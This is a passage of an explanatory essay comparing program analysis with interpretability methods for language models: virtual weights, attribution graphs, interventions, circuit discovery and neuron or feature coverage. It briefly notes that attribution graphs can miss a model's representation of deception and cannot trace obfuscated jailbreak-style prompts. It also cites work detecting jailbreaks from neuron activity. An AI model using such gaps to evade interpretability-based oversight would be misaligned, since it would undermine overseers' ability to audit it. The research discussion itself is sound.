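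"Spurious" also has a weaker meaning here than it does for a binary. In the jump example, offset 16 was spurious because no input could produce it. When two features never appeared together in 150 million tokens, nobody has ruled out an input that would activate both. The count of unused weights comes from a log of runs, so it compares S with D, the observed behaviour, rather than with T, the possible behaviour.

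Whether the difference matters depends on the analyst's purpose. Olah and colleagues point out that interference weights are real connections in the trained network, and mention a hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An analyst would like to remove these weights when studying what the network learned, but has to keep them when studying what an attacker could make it do. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore interference weights, but they are not fully convinced and ask others to scrutinize the claim seriously.

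### Discarding the small weights

The obvious way to shorten the list is to keep only the largest weights. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, build on this idea in WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features by the tokens that activate them. It has three steps:

1. Multiply the feature's encoder vector by the embedding matrix, and keep the tokens that score at least 4 standard deviations above the average (4.5 for two of the three models).
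2. Compute the virtual weights from features in earlier layers, and keep the features that score at least 3 standard deviations above the average. Add the tokens that describe those features to the list.
3. Run the model on each candidate token, and keep only those that activate the feature.

The third step requires running the model but needs no dataset. This step is included because large weights can be misleading. If the weights in a layer of 16,384 features were normally distributed noise, about 22 of them would still pass a threshold of 3.

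Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the strong connections with attribution graphs for inputs relevant to the feature. Many of the connections also appeared in the graphs, but some did not hold in every context. The method's descriptions were at least as good as those of existing methods for features that respond to particular tokens regardless of context. The researchers built a separate method, which uses recorded activity, for features that depend on the surrounding text.

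Connections that don't hold in every context make the analysis less precise. Discarding connections with small weights can also make it unsound, because a connection's contribution is the product of its weight and the source's activity. Suppose an analyst discards all virtual weights below 0.1. One feature has a weight of 0.4 and an activity of 0.5, so it contributes 0.2 to the target. Another has a weight of 0.02 and an activity of 50, so it contributes 1.0. The threshold keeps the first connection and discards the second, which contributes five times as much. Small weights can also add up. A hundred features with weights of 0.03 and activities of 1 contribute 3 in total, which may be enough to switch the target on, but the threshold discards them all.

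Evidence from trained models suggests this happens in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues weighted connections by how active the two features were together, many connections with extremely small virtual weights ranked among the strongest. The one-layer model in the Transformer Circuits Thread also has helpful and harmful weights of all sizes.

None of these papers describes thresholds in terms of soundness, but the jump example is directly comparable. An analyst who keeps only large weights shortens a sound list by deleting entries that look unlikely, and some of those entries are real. Discarding a weight safely would require a formal proof of an upper limit on the source's activity for every possible input. Without that proof, a threshold is at best "soundy" in the sense of the 2015 manifesto. The analyst can state the cutoff and measure its effect on sample text, but can't conclude that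 a discarded connection never matters.

### What the full table leaves out

If the analyst discards nothing, the full table satisfies premise 1 in a narrow sense, since it includes every direct path between two features in the replacement model, on every input. An exact zero in the table would prove that one feature never directly affects another, but two vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries almost never have an inner product of exactly zero. The sound conclusion is therefore that any feature might directly affect almost any later one, which is about as uninformative as an abstract interpreter returning "unknown" for every variable.

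Even this weak conclusion covers only direct paths. Ameisen and colleagues describe two other ways one feature can influence another. Attention heads can move the source feature's output to a different token position, or the source can activate other features that in turn activate the target.

An analyst can extend the table to attention. For a path through a single head, the number ⟨W_OV d_s , e_t⟩ is the same on every prompt. The path's contribution is this number multiplied by the source's activity and by the fraction of the head's attention on the source's position, which is always between 0 and 1. The large number of paths makes this difficult. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and at each layer a signal can pass through one head or skip them all, so there are 13¹², or about 23 trillion, paths through the network.

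Ameisen and colleagues add that such a table would be useful only to someone who also understands what determines where each head attends. A source feature can also influence this by changing the attention scores, an effect that both virtual weights and W_OV products omit.

Paths through other features are even harder to analyze, because each feature outputs nothing below a threshold. Multiplying the virtual weights along a path gives the right answer only if every feature on the path is active, which depends on the whole prompt.

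The features also come from transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained on recorded activity. The largest, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, took about 16 billion tokens to train and still has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Anything the network computes that the transcoder failed to learn is missing from the table, so an analysis that is sound for the replacement model is not necessarily sound for the original. Functions missed by the disassembler limited Nguyen and colleagues' jump-table analysis in a similar way.

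Wang's map avoids this problem by using the network's own heads and neurons, although these units are harder to interpret. But some of Wang's results also depend on running the model. In one experiment, Wang used the weights to find two directions in the residual stream that many heads share and that carry information about token position. Removing them eliminated 82–96% of in-context copying in six models. For the three GPT-2 models, the search used only weights, because GPT-2 stores position in a separate matrix. The three Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang had to run them on random tokens to find out how they represent position.

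### From structure to meaning

An analyst may know how a network's parts are connected but not what they represent. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* tests this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the analyst. The paper responds to a report by Takehi and colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a small network's weights which game the network had learned to play.

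Claude had no tools and worked from the roughly 125,000 weights of each small image classifier. It did well at local arithmetic. It inferred from statistics stored with the weights that one network had stopped training after three updates. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it worked out from the last layer that the outputs formed a group of four and a group of six, which are the vehicle and animal classes.

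Claude was much less reliable at identifying what the networks recognised. It identified CIFAR-10 correctly, but also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Another network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy and had a feature that responded most strongly to trees. Claude concluded that this network classified animal photographs and that the feature favoured the output "frog".

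The most informative test changed the order of the outputs in a CIFAR-10 network without changing what it computed. Claude still found the group of four at its new positions, but it named the outputs as if they were in the standard order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. Someone who had followed the calculation from the pixels to the outputs would not have needed the standard order. Claude appears to have recovered the structure from the weights and taken the names from its memory of the dataset.

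Most of these tests were run only once, and nobody asked Claude to calculate the network's output for a specific image, which would have directly tested whether it could follow the computation. The paper also acknowledges that tracing 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be beyond any reader. The failure therefore doesn't show that the meanings are absent from the weights.

Researchers who study language models usually label features by running the model, and those labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues named features by looking at the texts that activated them. They first thought one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that came after the points where it was active. When they checked its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it was more specific and responded to adding a number ending in 6 and a number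 ending in 9.

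## Tracing a network on a single prompt

The full table of virtual weights includes connections between features that may never be active together. Running the network on one prompt leaves far fewer connections to examine, because only about a hundred transcoder features are active at each token position and inactive features send nothing along their connections. An attribution graph of the active features corresponds to a log of one program run, so it is a good test of premise 3, that dynamic results are exact for the runs that took place.

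### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues build each graph in six steps:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its activations, including where each head attends.
2. Replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction of it.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their recorded values, so that they act as constants.
4. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstruction.
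5. Compute an edge from each active feature, token embedding and error term to each later feature and output logit.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Steps 2 to 4 produce what they call a local replacement model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature switches on, so the input to a feature is a plain sum:

```
edge from feature s to node t:   A_st = a_s × w_st
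total input to t:                sum of the edges from all earlier nodes
```

Here a_s is the activity of s on this prompt, and w_st is the virtual weight plus a term for every route through attention heads, scaled by the attention recorded on this prompt. An invented feature might receive the following inputs:

| Source | Activity | Weight on this prompt | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature at the same token | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
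| Feature at an earlier token, through a head that puts 30% of its attention there | 10 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Embedding of the current token | | | −0.5 |
| Error terms | | | 0.8 |
| **Total input** | | | **3.5** |

One of the first prompts Ameisen and colleagues traced was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer research model completes with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter, and these feed features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph does not cover.

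Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If A now denotes the matrix of scaled edges, the total strength of all paths between any two nodes is given by A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

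### What is exact by construction

The local replacement model reproduces every activation and logit of the original network on the chosen prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that this holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

The error term makes the local replacement model match the original model on the prompt, however poor the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP computes x², and x is 3 on the prompt, so the output is 9. A transcoder that computes 2x gives 6, so the error term is 3 and the local replacement model computes 2x + 3. That is also 9 when x is 3, but when x is 2 the MLP gives 4 and the replacement gives 7. Even a useless transcoder that always returned 0 would match exactly on the prompt, with an error term of 9.

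| Part of the analysis | Status on the traced prompt |
|---|---|
| Recorded activations and attention patterns | exact |
| Outputs of the local replacement model | exact, because the error terms fill every gap |
| Edges into a feature adding up to its input | exact before pruning |
| Features as the steps the network used | approximate |
| Pruned graph | approximate |
| Names given to features | a researcher's interpretation |

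Two graphs can both be exact in this sense and still show different mechanisms. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from a separate transcoder for each layer contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the whole path with features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also observe Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another, which the cross-layer graph does not show. If the original network works that way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it even though it matches every number.

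A log of a program's jumps avoids this problem because it records jumps between the program's own instructions. The network's equivalent is the raw record of activations, which is just as exact. An attribution graph translates that record into units the network doesn't have. To do the same to a binary, an analyst would rewrite every function, run the rewrite, and correct each return value to match the original's log. The corrected rewrite would reproduce the run even if its functions worked differently from the originals.

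The translation also requires a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor.

### How much of the output the features explain

Removing the error terms leaves the plain replacement model, which, as Barez and colleagues note, picks the same next token as the original on only about half of prompts. This test is demanding because one mistake anywhere in the network can change the final token. Agreement also depends on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but on prompts from its own experiments. The figure of about half comes from varied text without the easy cases.

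Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than error terms, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an analyst can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In two example graphs for one prompt, each built with 10 million features, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37.

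The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because errors accumulate along a path. Suppose an output depends on a chain of three features, and each gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error term. Completeness across the three is 0.80, but only 0.8³, or 51%, of the influence leads back to the prompt. Longer chains lose more, which would explain why per-layer transcoders score so much worse on replacement than on completeness. On an analogy prompt, paths averaged 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

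Newer transcoders still leave large errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, that can distribute 360 active features per token unevenly among the layers. This transcoder had higher replacement and completeness scores than the designs it was compared with, but it left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. With the same number of active features in every layer, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in layers 15 to 19, and flexible allocation reduced it there by less than two percentage points.

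### Testing a graph by intervention

None of these scores shows whether the original network uses the mechanism in the graph. To find out, researchers change a feature's activity in the original network and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the separate paths predict, and the 8 is what adding 9 to 9 would give. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not its exact value.

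To test graphs more systematically, researchers ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. The Spearman correlation between a source's influence in the graph and its measured effect was 0.72. Sources with more influence in the graph therefore usually had larger effects, but Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so this result doesn't show that the graph predicted the size of those effects.

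A third experiment tested how faithfully the local replacement model reproduces the original model's mechanism by applying the same perturbation to both. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the changes could diverge drastically. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better, but with them the replacement model matched the original slightly less well in direction and clearly less well in size.

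Some features of the intervention tests make a positive result easier to get:

- The researchers held attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the tests could not reveal effects that work through attention.
- They often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original activity before the output changed, instead of just setting it to zero.
- In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.
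- A direct edge is almost certain to pass, because the intervention repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. If the graph has A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, suppressing A will reduce B nearly automatically. The informative result is what then happens to C and the word.

### Frozen attention and the "Aunt Sally" prompt

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit, so it correctly shows where the name came from, but not why the heads attended to that token. Earlier work on induction heads explains that they attended to it because it follows a previous "Aunt". The graph omits this step because step 3 of the construction treated the attention pattern as a constant. Ameisen and colleagues call such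 graphs "essentially useless" when the important computation is choosing where to attend.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a method for this step. They used sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct an activation from itself, to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. An attention score then splits into one term for each pair of features:

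```
x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_a Σ_b  z_a z_b (f_aᵀ W_QK f_b)  + bias and error terms
```

Here f_a is the direction of a feature at the attending position, f_b is the direction of a feature at the position it attends to, and z_a and z_b are the features' activities. A second calculation, called a head loading, gives the share of each graph edge that passes through a particular head.

Applied to "Aunt Sally", the method found heads that look for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. It also found earlier heads that copy the information "the last word was Aunt" onto the "Sally" token. Kamath and colleagues then scaled down the aunt-and-uncle features on "Sally", but only in the attention computation of the heads that mattered most. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for an aunt. This required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but fewer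 than half as many when they froze the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how a model answers when asked whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others respond when they don't. Replacing part of the "yellow" signal in these heads with "red" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence for the mechanism one might expect, in which the model recalls the fruit's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

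Query-key attributions explain attention scores, but not the resulting attention pattern. A token with a score of 3 gets 88% of the attention if its only competitor scores 1, and 12% if the competitor scores 5. Explaining why a token scored 3 is therefore not enough to explain how much attention it gets, and researchers still have to look for the important competitors by hand. Switching to sparse autoencoders also has a drawback, because edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may be more specific to the prompt.

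### Suppressed features

A feature can matter because it is off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, certain "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people or facts suppress them. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 3 from its default inputs and −5 from features for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2, so it stays off and the model answers the question. The graph contains only active features, so it omits both the "can't answer" feature and its suppression.

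A log of executed instructions also leaves out the code on a branch that the program skipped, but it includes the branch instruction, so an analyst can see that there was an alternative and which condition ruled it out. An attribution graph doesn't show that there was an alternative. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known name such as Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works when an analyst already suspects what the alternative was. Otherwise there are tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

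### Error nodes and tracing without transcoders

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an analyst who traces an output back to one cannot go any further. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malware, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace what activated the refusal features. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. This seriously limits security work, because attackers often write unusual prompts on purpose.

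One way to avoid reconstruction error is to trace the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, on sentence openings such as "The parents", where the next verb must be "are" rather than "is". They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs by replacing all the other neurons' values with averages and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. Earlier attempts needed far more units, partly because they used the entries of the MLP's output vector instead of the neurons inside the MLP, which made circuits about 100 times larger.

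Arora and colleagues call this score faithfulness. It measures behaviour, so a high value does not prove that an account of the mechanism is correct, though a low value is a reason to doubt it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits interpreted in an earlier study of sparse features had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 is perfect.

Neurons with several meanings are harder to label. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the labelling by grouping neurons according to which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote. A language model then describes each group, and a good description lets another model predict the group's behaviour. On questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, the automatic descriptions scored about as well as human ones on what drives each group, and better on how the group affects the output.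 The tracing still treats attention patterns as constants, so it would not explain "Aunt Sally" either.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) starts from attention instead. Its method, ACC++, takes one head attending to one token and splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components. It then removes the most important contributions, one at a time, until the head's attention to that token drops below a threshold. It accounts for competing tokens by recalculating the softmax after each removal. The removed contributions become edges, and the method repeats the procedure for the earlier heads they came from.

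ACC++ was tested on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should end with "Alice". Its graphs for Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for its predecessor. An automated test found that 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that reliably distinguished them from random text, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma model. ACC++ treats each MLP as a single block, so it explains attention but not what the MLPs compute.

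Even without a transcoder, a component's contribution can differ from its causal effect. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces credit backwards through a network's own heads and MLPs, including the calculations that determine attention. On the same kind of sentence, its graphs for GPT-2 small recovered three sets of connections that other researchers had established by intervention. But components in the first layer received a lot of credit on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues changed the sentences so that no name was repeated, credit to the known mechanism fell sharply, while credit to the first layer barely changed. The first-layer components contribute a roughly constant amount, which a single prompt would not have revealed.

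### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection, and applies it to its own graphs, whose nodes are pieces of the weights. It argues that a full explanation of a network should be a computational graph, meaning an algorithm that someone could run to get the network's output. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on one input, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can calculate the output from it without going back to the original network.

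Suppose a network has two internal values, x = 3 and y = 4, and outputs 12, and an attribution method assigns 6 to each value. The network might be computing x × y, with the credit divided equally, or it might be computing 2x + 1.5y. Both functions fit the attribution graph, but if x becomes 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 6.

Attributions can also misjudge the size of an influence. Bushnaq and colleagues point to attention heads that already put nearly all their attention on one token. If two tokens have scores of 10 and 0, the first gets 99.995% of the attention. A small change to its score makes almost no difference, so a method that multiplies the score by the slope of the softmax estimates the score's effect at about 0.0005. Reducing the score to 0 would lower the attention by about 0.5, roughly a thousand times the estimate.

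Transcoder graphs come closer to a computational graph, because an analyst knows each feature's weights and threshold and can rerun the local replacement model after changing a feature. But that model's error terms and attention patterns are copied from one run of the original network, so an analyst would have to copy new ones for each new prompt. The replacement model without these copies predicts the same next token as the original network only about half the time.

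### What a validated graph establishes

A graph that has passed intervention tests supports a causal claim about what the network itself did on a prompt. On "calc: 36+59=", suppressing the features for the final digits in the original network changed the last digit of the answer, so those features helped to produce it. This claim doesn't depend on the transcoder being accurate elsewhere. But it covers only groups of features and the direction of their effects, with attention held fixed, and other mechanisms may also have contributed to the answer.

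Premise 3 therefore holds for the record of activations but not for the explanation built on it. The difference is greatest for claims that something did not happen. If a function is missing from a complete log of a program's calls, the program did not call it during that run, but a network may have represented deception on a prompt even if the attribution graph has no feature for it. The transcoder may have split the representation among features with other names or left it in an error term. Pruning may have removed it from the graph, or the representation may have affected only where heads attended.

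## How many prompts are enough

An attribution graph explains one prompt, but most questions about a network concern prompts that nobody has traced. Dynamic results cover only behaviour that occurred in the observed runs (premise 4). Software testers face the same limit, but they can use coverage metrics to find code their tests have not reached. A standard transformer uses all its layers on every prompt, so researchers cannot measure coverage by counting skipped branches. They have instead tried counting neurons, features, pairs of units and regions of the input space.

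### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which treats a neuron as covered once any test input raises its value above a chosen threshold:

```
neuron coverage = neurons above the threshold on at least one test input / all neurons
```

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares neuron coverage to statement coverage in programs. DeepXplore searches for inputs that raise neuron coverage and also make several networks built for the same task disagree, so at least one must be wrong. It exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total, including a driving network that would have steered a car into a guard rail. DeepXplore searched for disagreements directly, so these results don't show that higher coverage exposed the errors.

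This definition is easy to satisfy, because a single high value covers a neuron, whatever other values the neuron can take. Later metrics are stricter. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides each neuron's range on the training data into k sections and counts how many the tests reach. Suppose a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and the tests give it values of 1, 1.5 and 9. The neuron is covered under the original definition with a threshold of 0, but the tests reach only two of five equal sections, or 40% of its range. Other metrics count neurons that the tests push outside their training range, or neurons that were among the most active in their layer.

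The stricter metrics have not settled whether coverage is worth pursuing. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found only a limited correlation between the two, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) argues that high coverage does not show that a testing method is effective.

*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) describes neuron coverage in language models as still largely unexplored. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that coverage differs between ordinary queries and jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A classifier using neuron activity told them apart with 93.61% accuracy. This can help recognise known kinds of attack, but it doesn't show how much of a model's behaviour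 a test set has exercised.

### Features, pairs and regions

Features are easier to interpret than neurons, so an analyst could use a list of inactive features to choose what to test next. *Less is Enough* (2026) measures a dataset's coverage by checking which task-relevant features its texts activate. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025), on the order of 10,000 prompts activated more than 99% of the features in several sparse autoencoders trained on a model's first layer. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features may activate very rarely or never. A feature that no input can activate keeps coverage below 100%, like the spurious fourth target in the jump example.

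The result also depends on how finely the features divide the network's activity. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became less general as the transcoder grew. Two analysts who run the same prompts through the same network can therefore report different coverage if they use different transcoders.

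Even 100% coverage can miss a behaviour that depends on a combination. Suppose a network makes an error when the activities of three features add up to more than 2.5:

| Prompt | French text | Medicine | A number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tested | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tested | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not tested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The first two prompts activate every feature, and all three tested prompts together activate every pair. Feature coverage and pair coverage are both 100%, but the error has never occurred. The same would be true if the three columns were neurons.

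*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes stricter metrics for counting pairs, which check whether a change in one neuron independently affects a neuron in the next layer. Counting triples would reveal the error in the table, but not an error that requires four features. A transcoder with 30 million features has about 4.5 × 10²¹ triples.

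An analyst could instead divide the inputs into regions and test one prompt from each. If the regions are French or not French, and medical or not medical, four prompts cover them all. None of the four has to contain a number, so the tests can still miss the error. Dalla Preda and colleagues showed for programs that the regions must separate all the cases that differ in relevant ways. In a small program, an analyst can read those regions from the conditions in the code. For the neural network, the analyst would have to already know that language, topic and numbers interact.

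A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that researchers identify as responsible for a task. A circuit that matches the network on a few inputs can stop matching after small changes to them, so *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) requires the two to agree throughout a continuous region around each chosen input, consisting of all inputs within a small distance of it. This covers infinitely many inputs, but none outside the chosen regions.

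### All 10,000 two-digit additions

For one narrow task, Ameisen and colleagues could test every input, so they did not need a coverage metric. They ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, a very small-scale version of Ernst's exhaustive dynamic analysis. A 100-by-100 plot of a feature's activity then shows every pair for which the feature is active.

They then kept the features that were active on at least 10 of the prompts and examined the virtual weights between them. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on these problems, which gives at most 4.3 million pairs. Most of the connections were interpretable, unlike the largest weights of the game-naming feature described earlier. Restricting the features to one task removed much of the interference.

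The resulting graph applies to addition in general rather than to one sum. "Add" features respond to one of the two numbers, for example one ending in 9. "Lookup table" features respond to a combination of the two, like the earlier 6 + 9 feature, and activate "sum" features, which represent properties of the answer. The lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both feed into features that promote numbers ending in 5.

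Ameisen and colleagues also explain why the network needs the lookup step. If a feature reads the two numbers separately, its input is g(x) + h(y), where g and h are the contributions of each number. Swapping the second numbers between two problems leaves the total unchanged:

```
input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)
```

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on both problems on the left. It would then also exceed it on at least one of the problems on the right, whose sums are 4 and 6. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum of 5 in general without an intermediate step. This follows from the form of the calculation and does not depend on running the 10,000 prompts.

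The coverage is complete only for prompts in this one format, which excludes prompts such as "What is 36 plus 59?" The graph also leaves out paths through attention and any feature active on fewer than 10 prompts, so it would miss a feature that responds to a single sum.

The approach does not extend to open text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. The addition prompts also vary in only two known ways, so the researchers could arrange them in a grid and see which pattern each feature followed. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways ordinary prompts differ.

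### One task, several circuits

A few prompts would be enough if a network always handled a task the same way. Many methods for finding circuits assume this. They score each connection's importance on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the highest-scoring connections.

Franco and colleagues found that the circuit can depend on the prompt's structure. They traced many sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, using both orders of the names and 15 wordings. The circuits fell into two groups by name order in GPT-2 small, but grouped by wording in Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 small, the same attention head moves the answer to the output in both groups, but it uses different signals to find the name. When the correct name comes second, earlier heads mark it as the second item in a pair. When it comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. An analyst who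 traced only one order could describe the mechanism for that order correctly but be wrong about the other order.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reports an even sharper division when GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. Circuits for 1,000 sentences formed two groups according to the sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Because nobody can list every template, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

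Circuits with different connections can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits' connections differed, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the token-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

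Even repeated extractions from the same group gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the tests distinguished them.

It is therefore more informative to test whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) did this for 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one of the two circuits did in 86, and neither did in 7.

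In one task, the prompt listed several objects and the box that held each, and the model had to name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed which tokens appeared, while Rai and colleagues changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter. The results are compatible if networks reuse a mechanism across different words more readily than across different structures.

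A circuit's high score on varied prompts does not show that the network uses one mechanism for all of them. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from equal numbers of arithmetic and box prompts. It scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes, while the circuit found on arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes. The mixed circuit's connections came largely from the circuits found on each type of prompt alone.

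How much the circuits for different prompts appear to overlap also depends on the size of their parts. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks with circuits made of individual neurons. For heads and blocks, a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the task's prompts. For neurons, the figure was 3.9%. But the circuits of heads and blocks were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did.

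Graphs made of features also agree somewhat across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) compared attribution graphs for 100 prompts per concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. The graphs differed at the edges, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Tracing several prompts can therefore identify features that are likely to matter on similar prompts, but it doesn't show what else the network may do on them.

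### Testing the worst cases

An average can conceal failures on a small share of prompts. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. They combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others that supplied replacement values for the parts outside the circuit, which gave a million pairs per task. They measured the difference between the circuit's predictions and the model's with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

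| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the person receiving an object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Complete a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

On the name task, many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may be dormant in ordinary contexts and become active for these objects. The dataset contained only eight objects, so the circuit may fail on other, untested ones. The year circuit was more reliable, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases.

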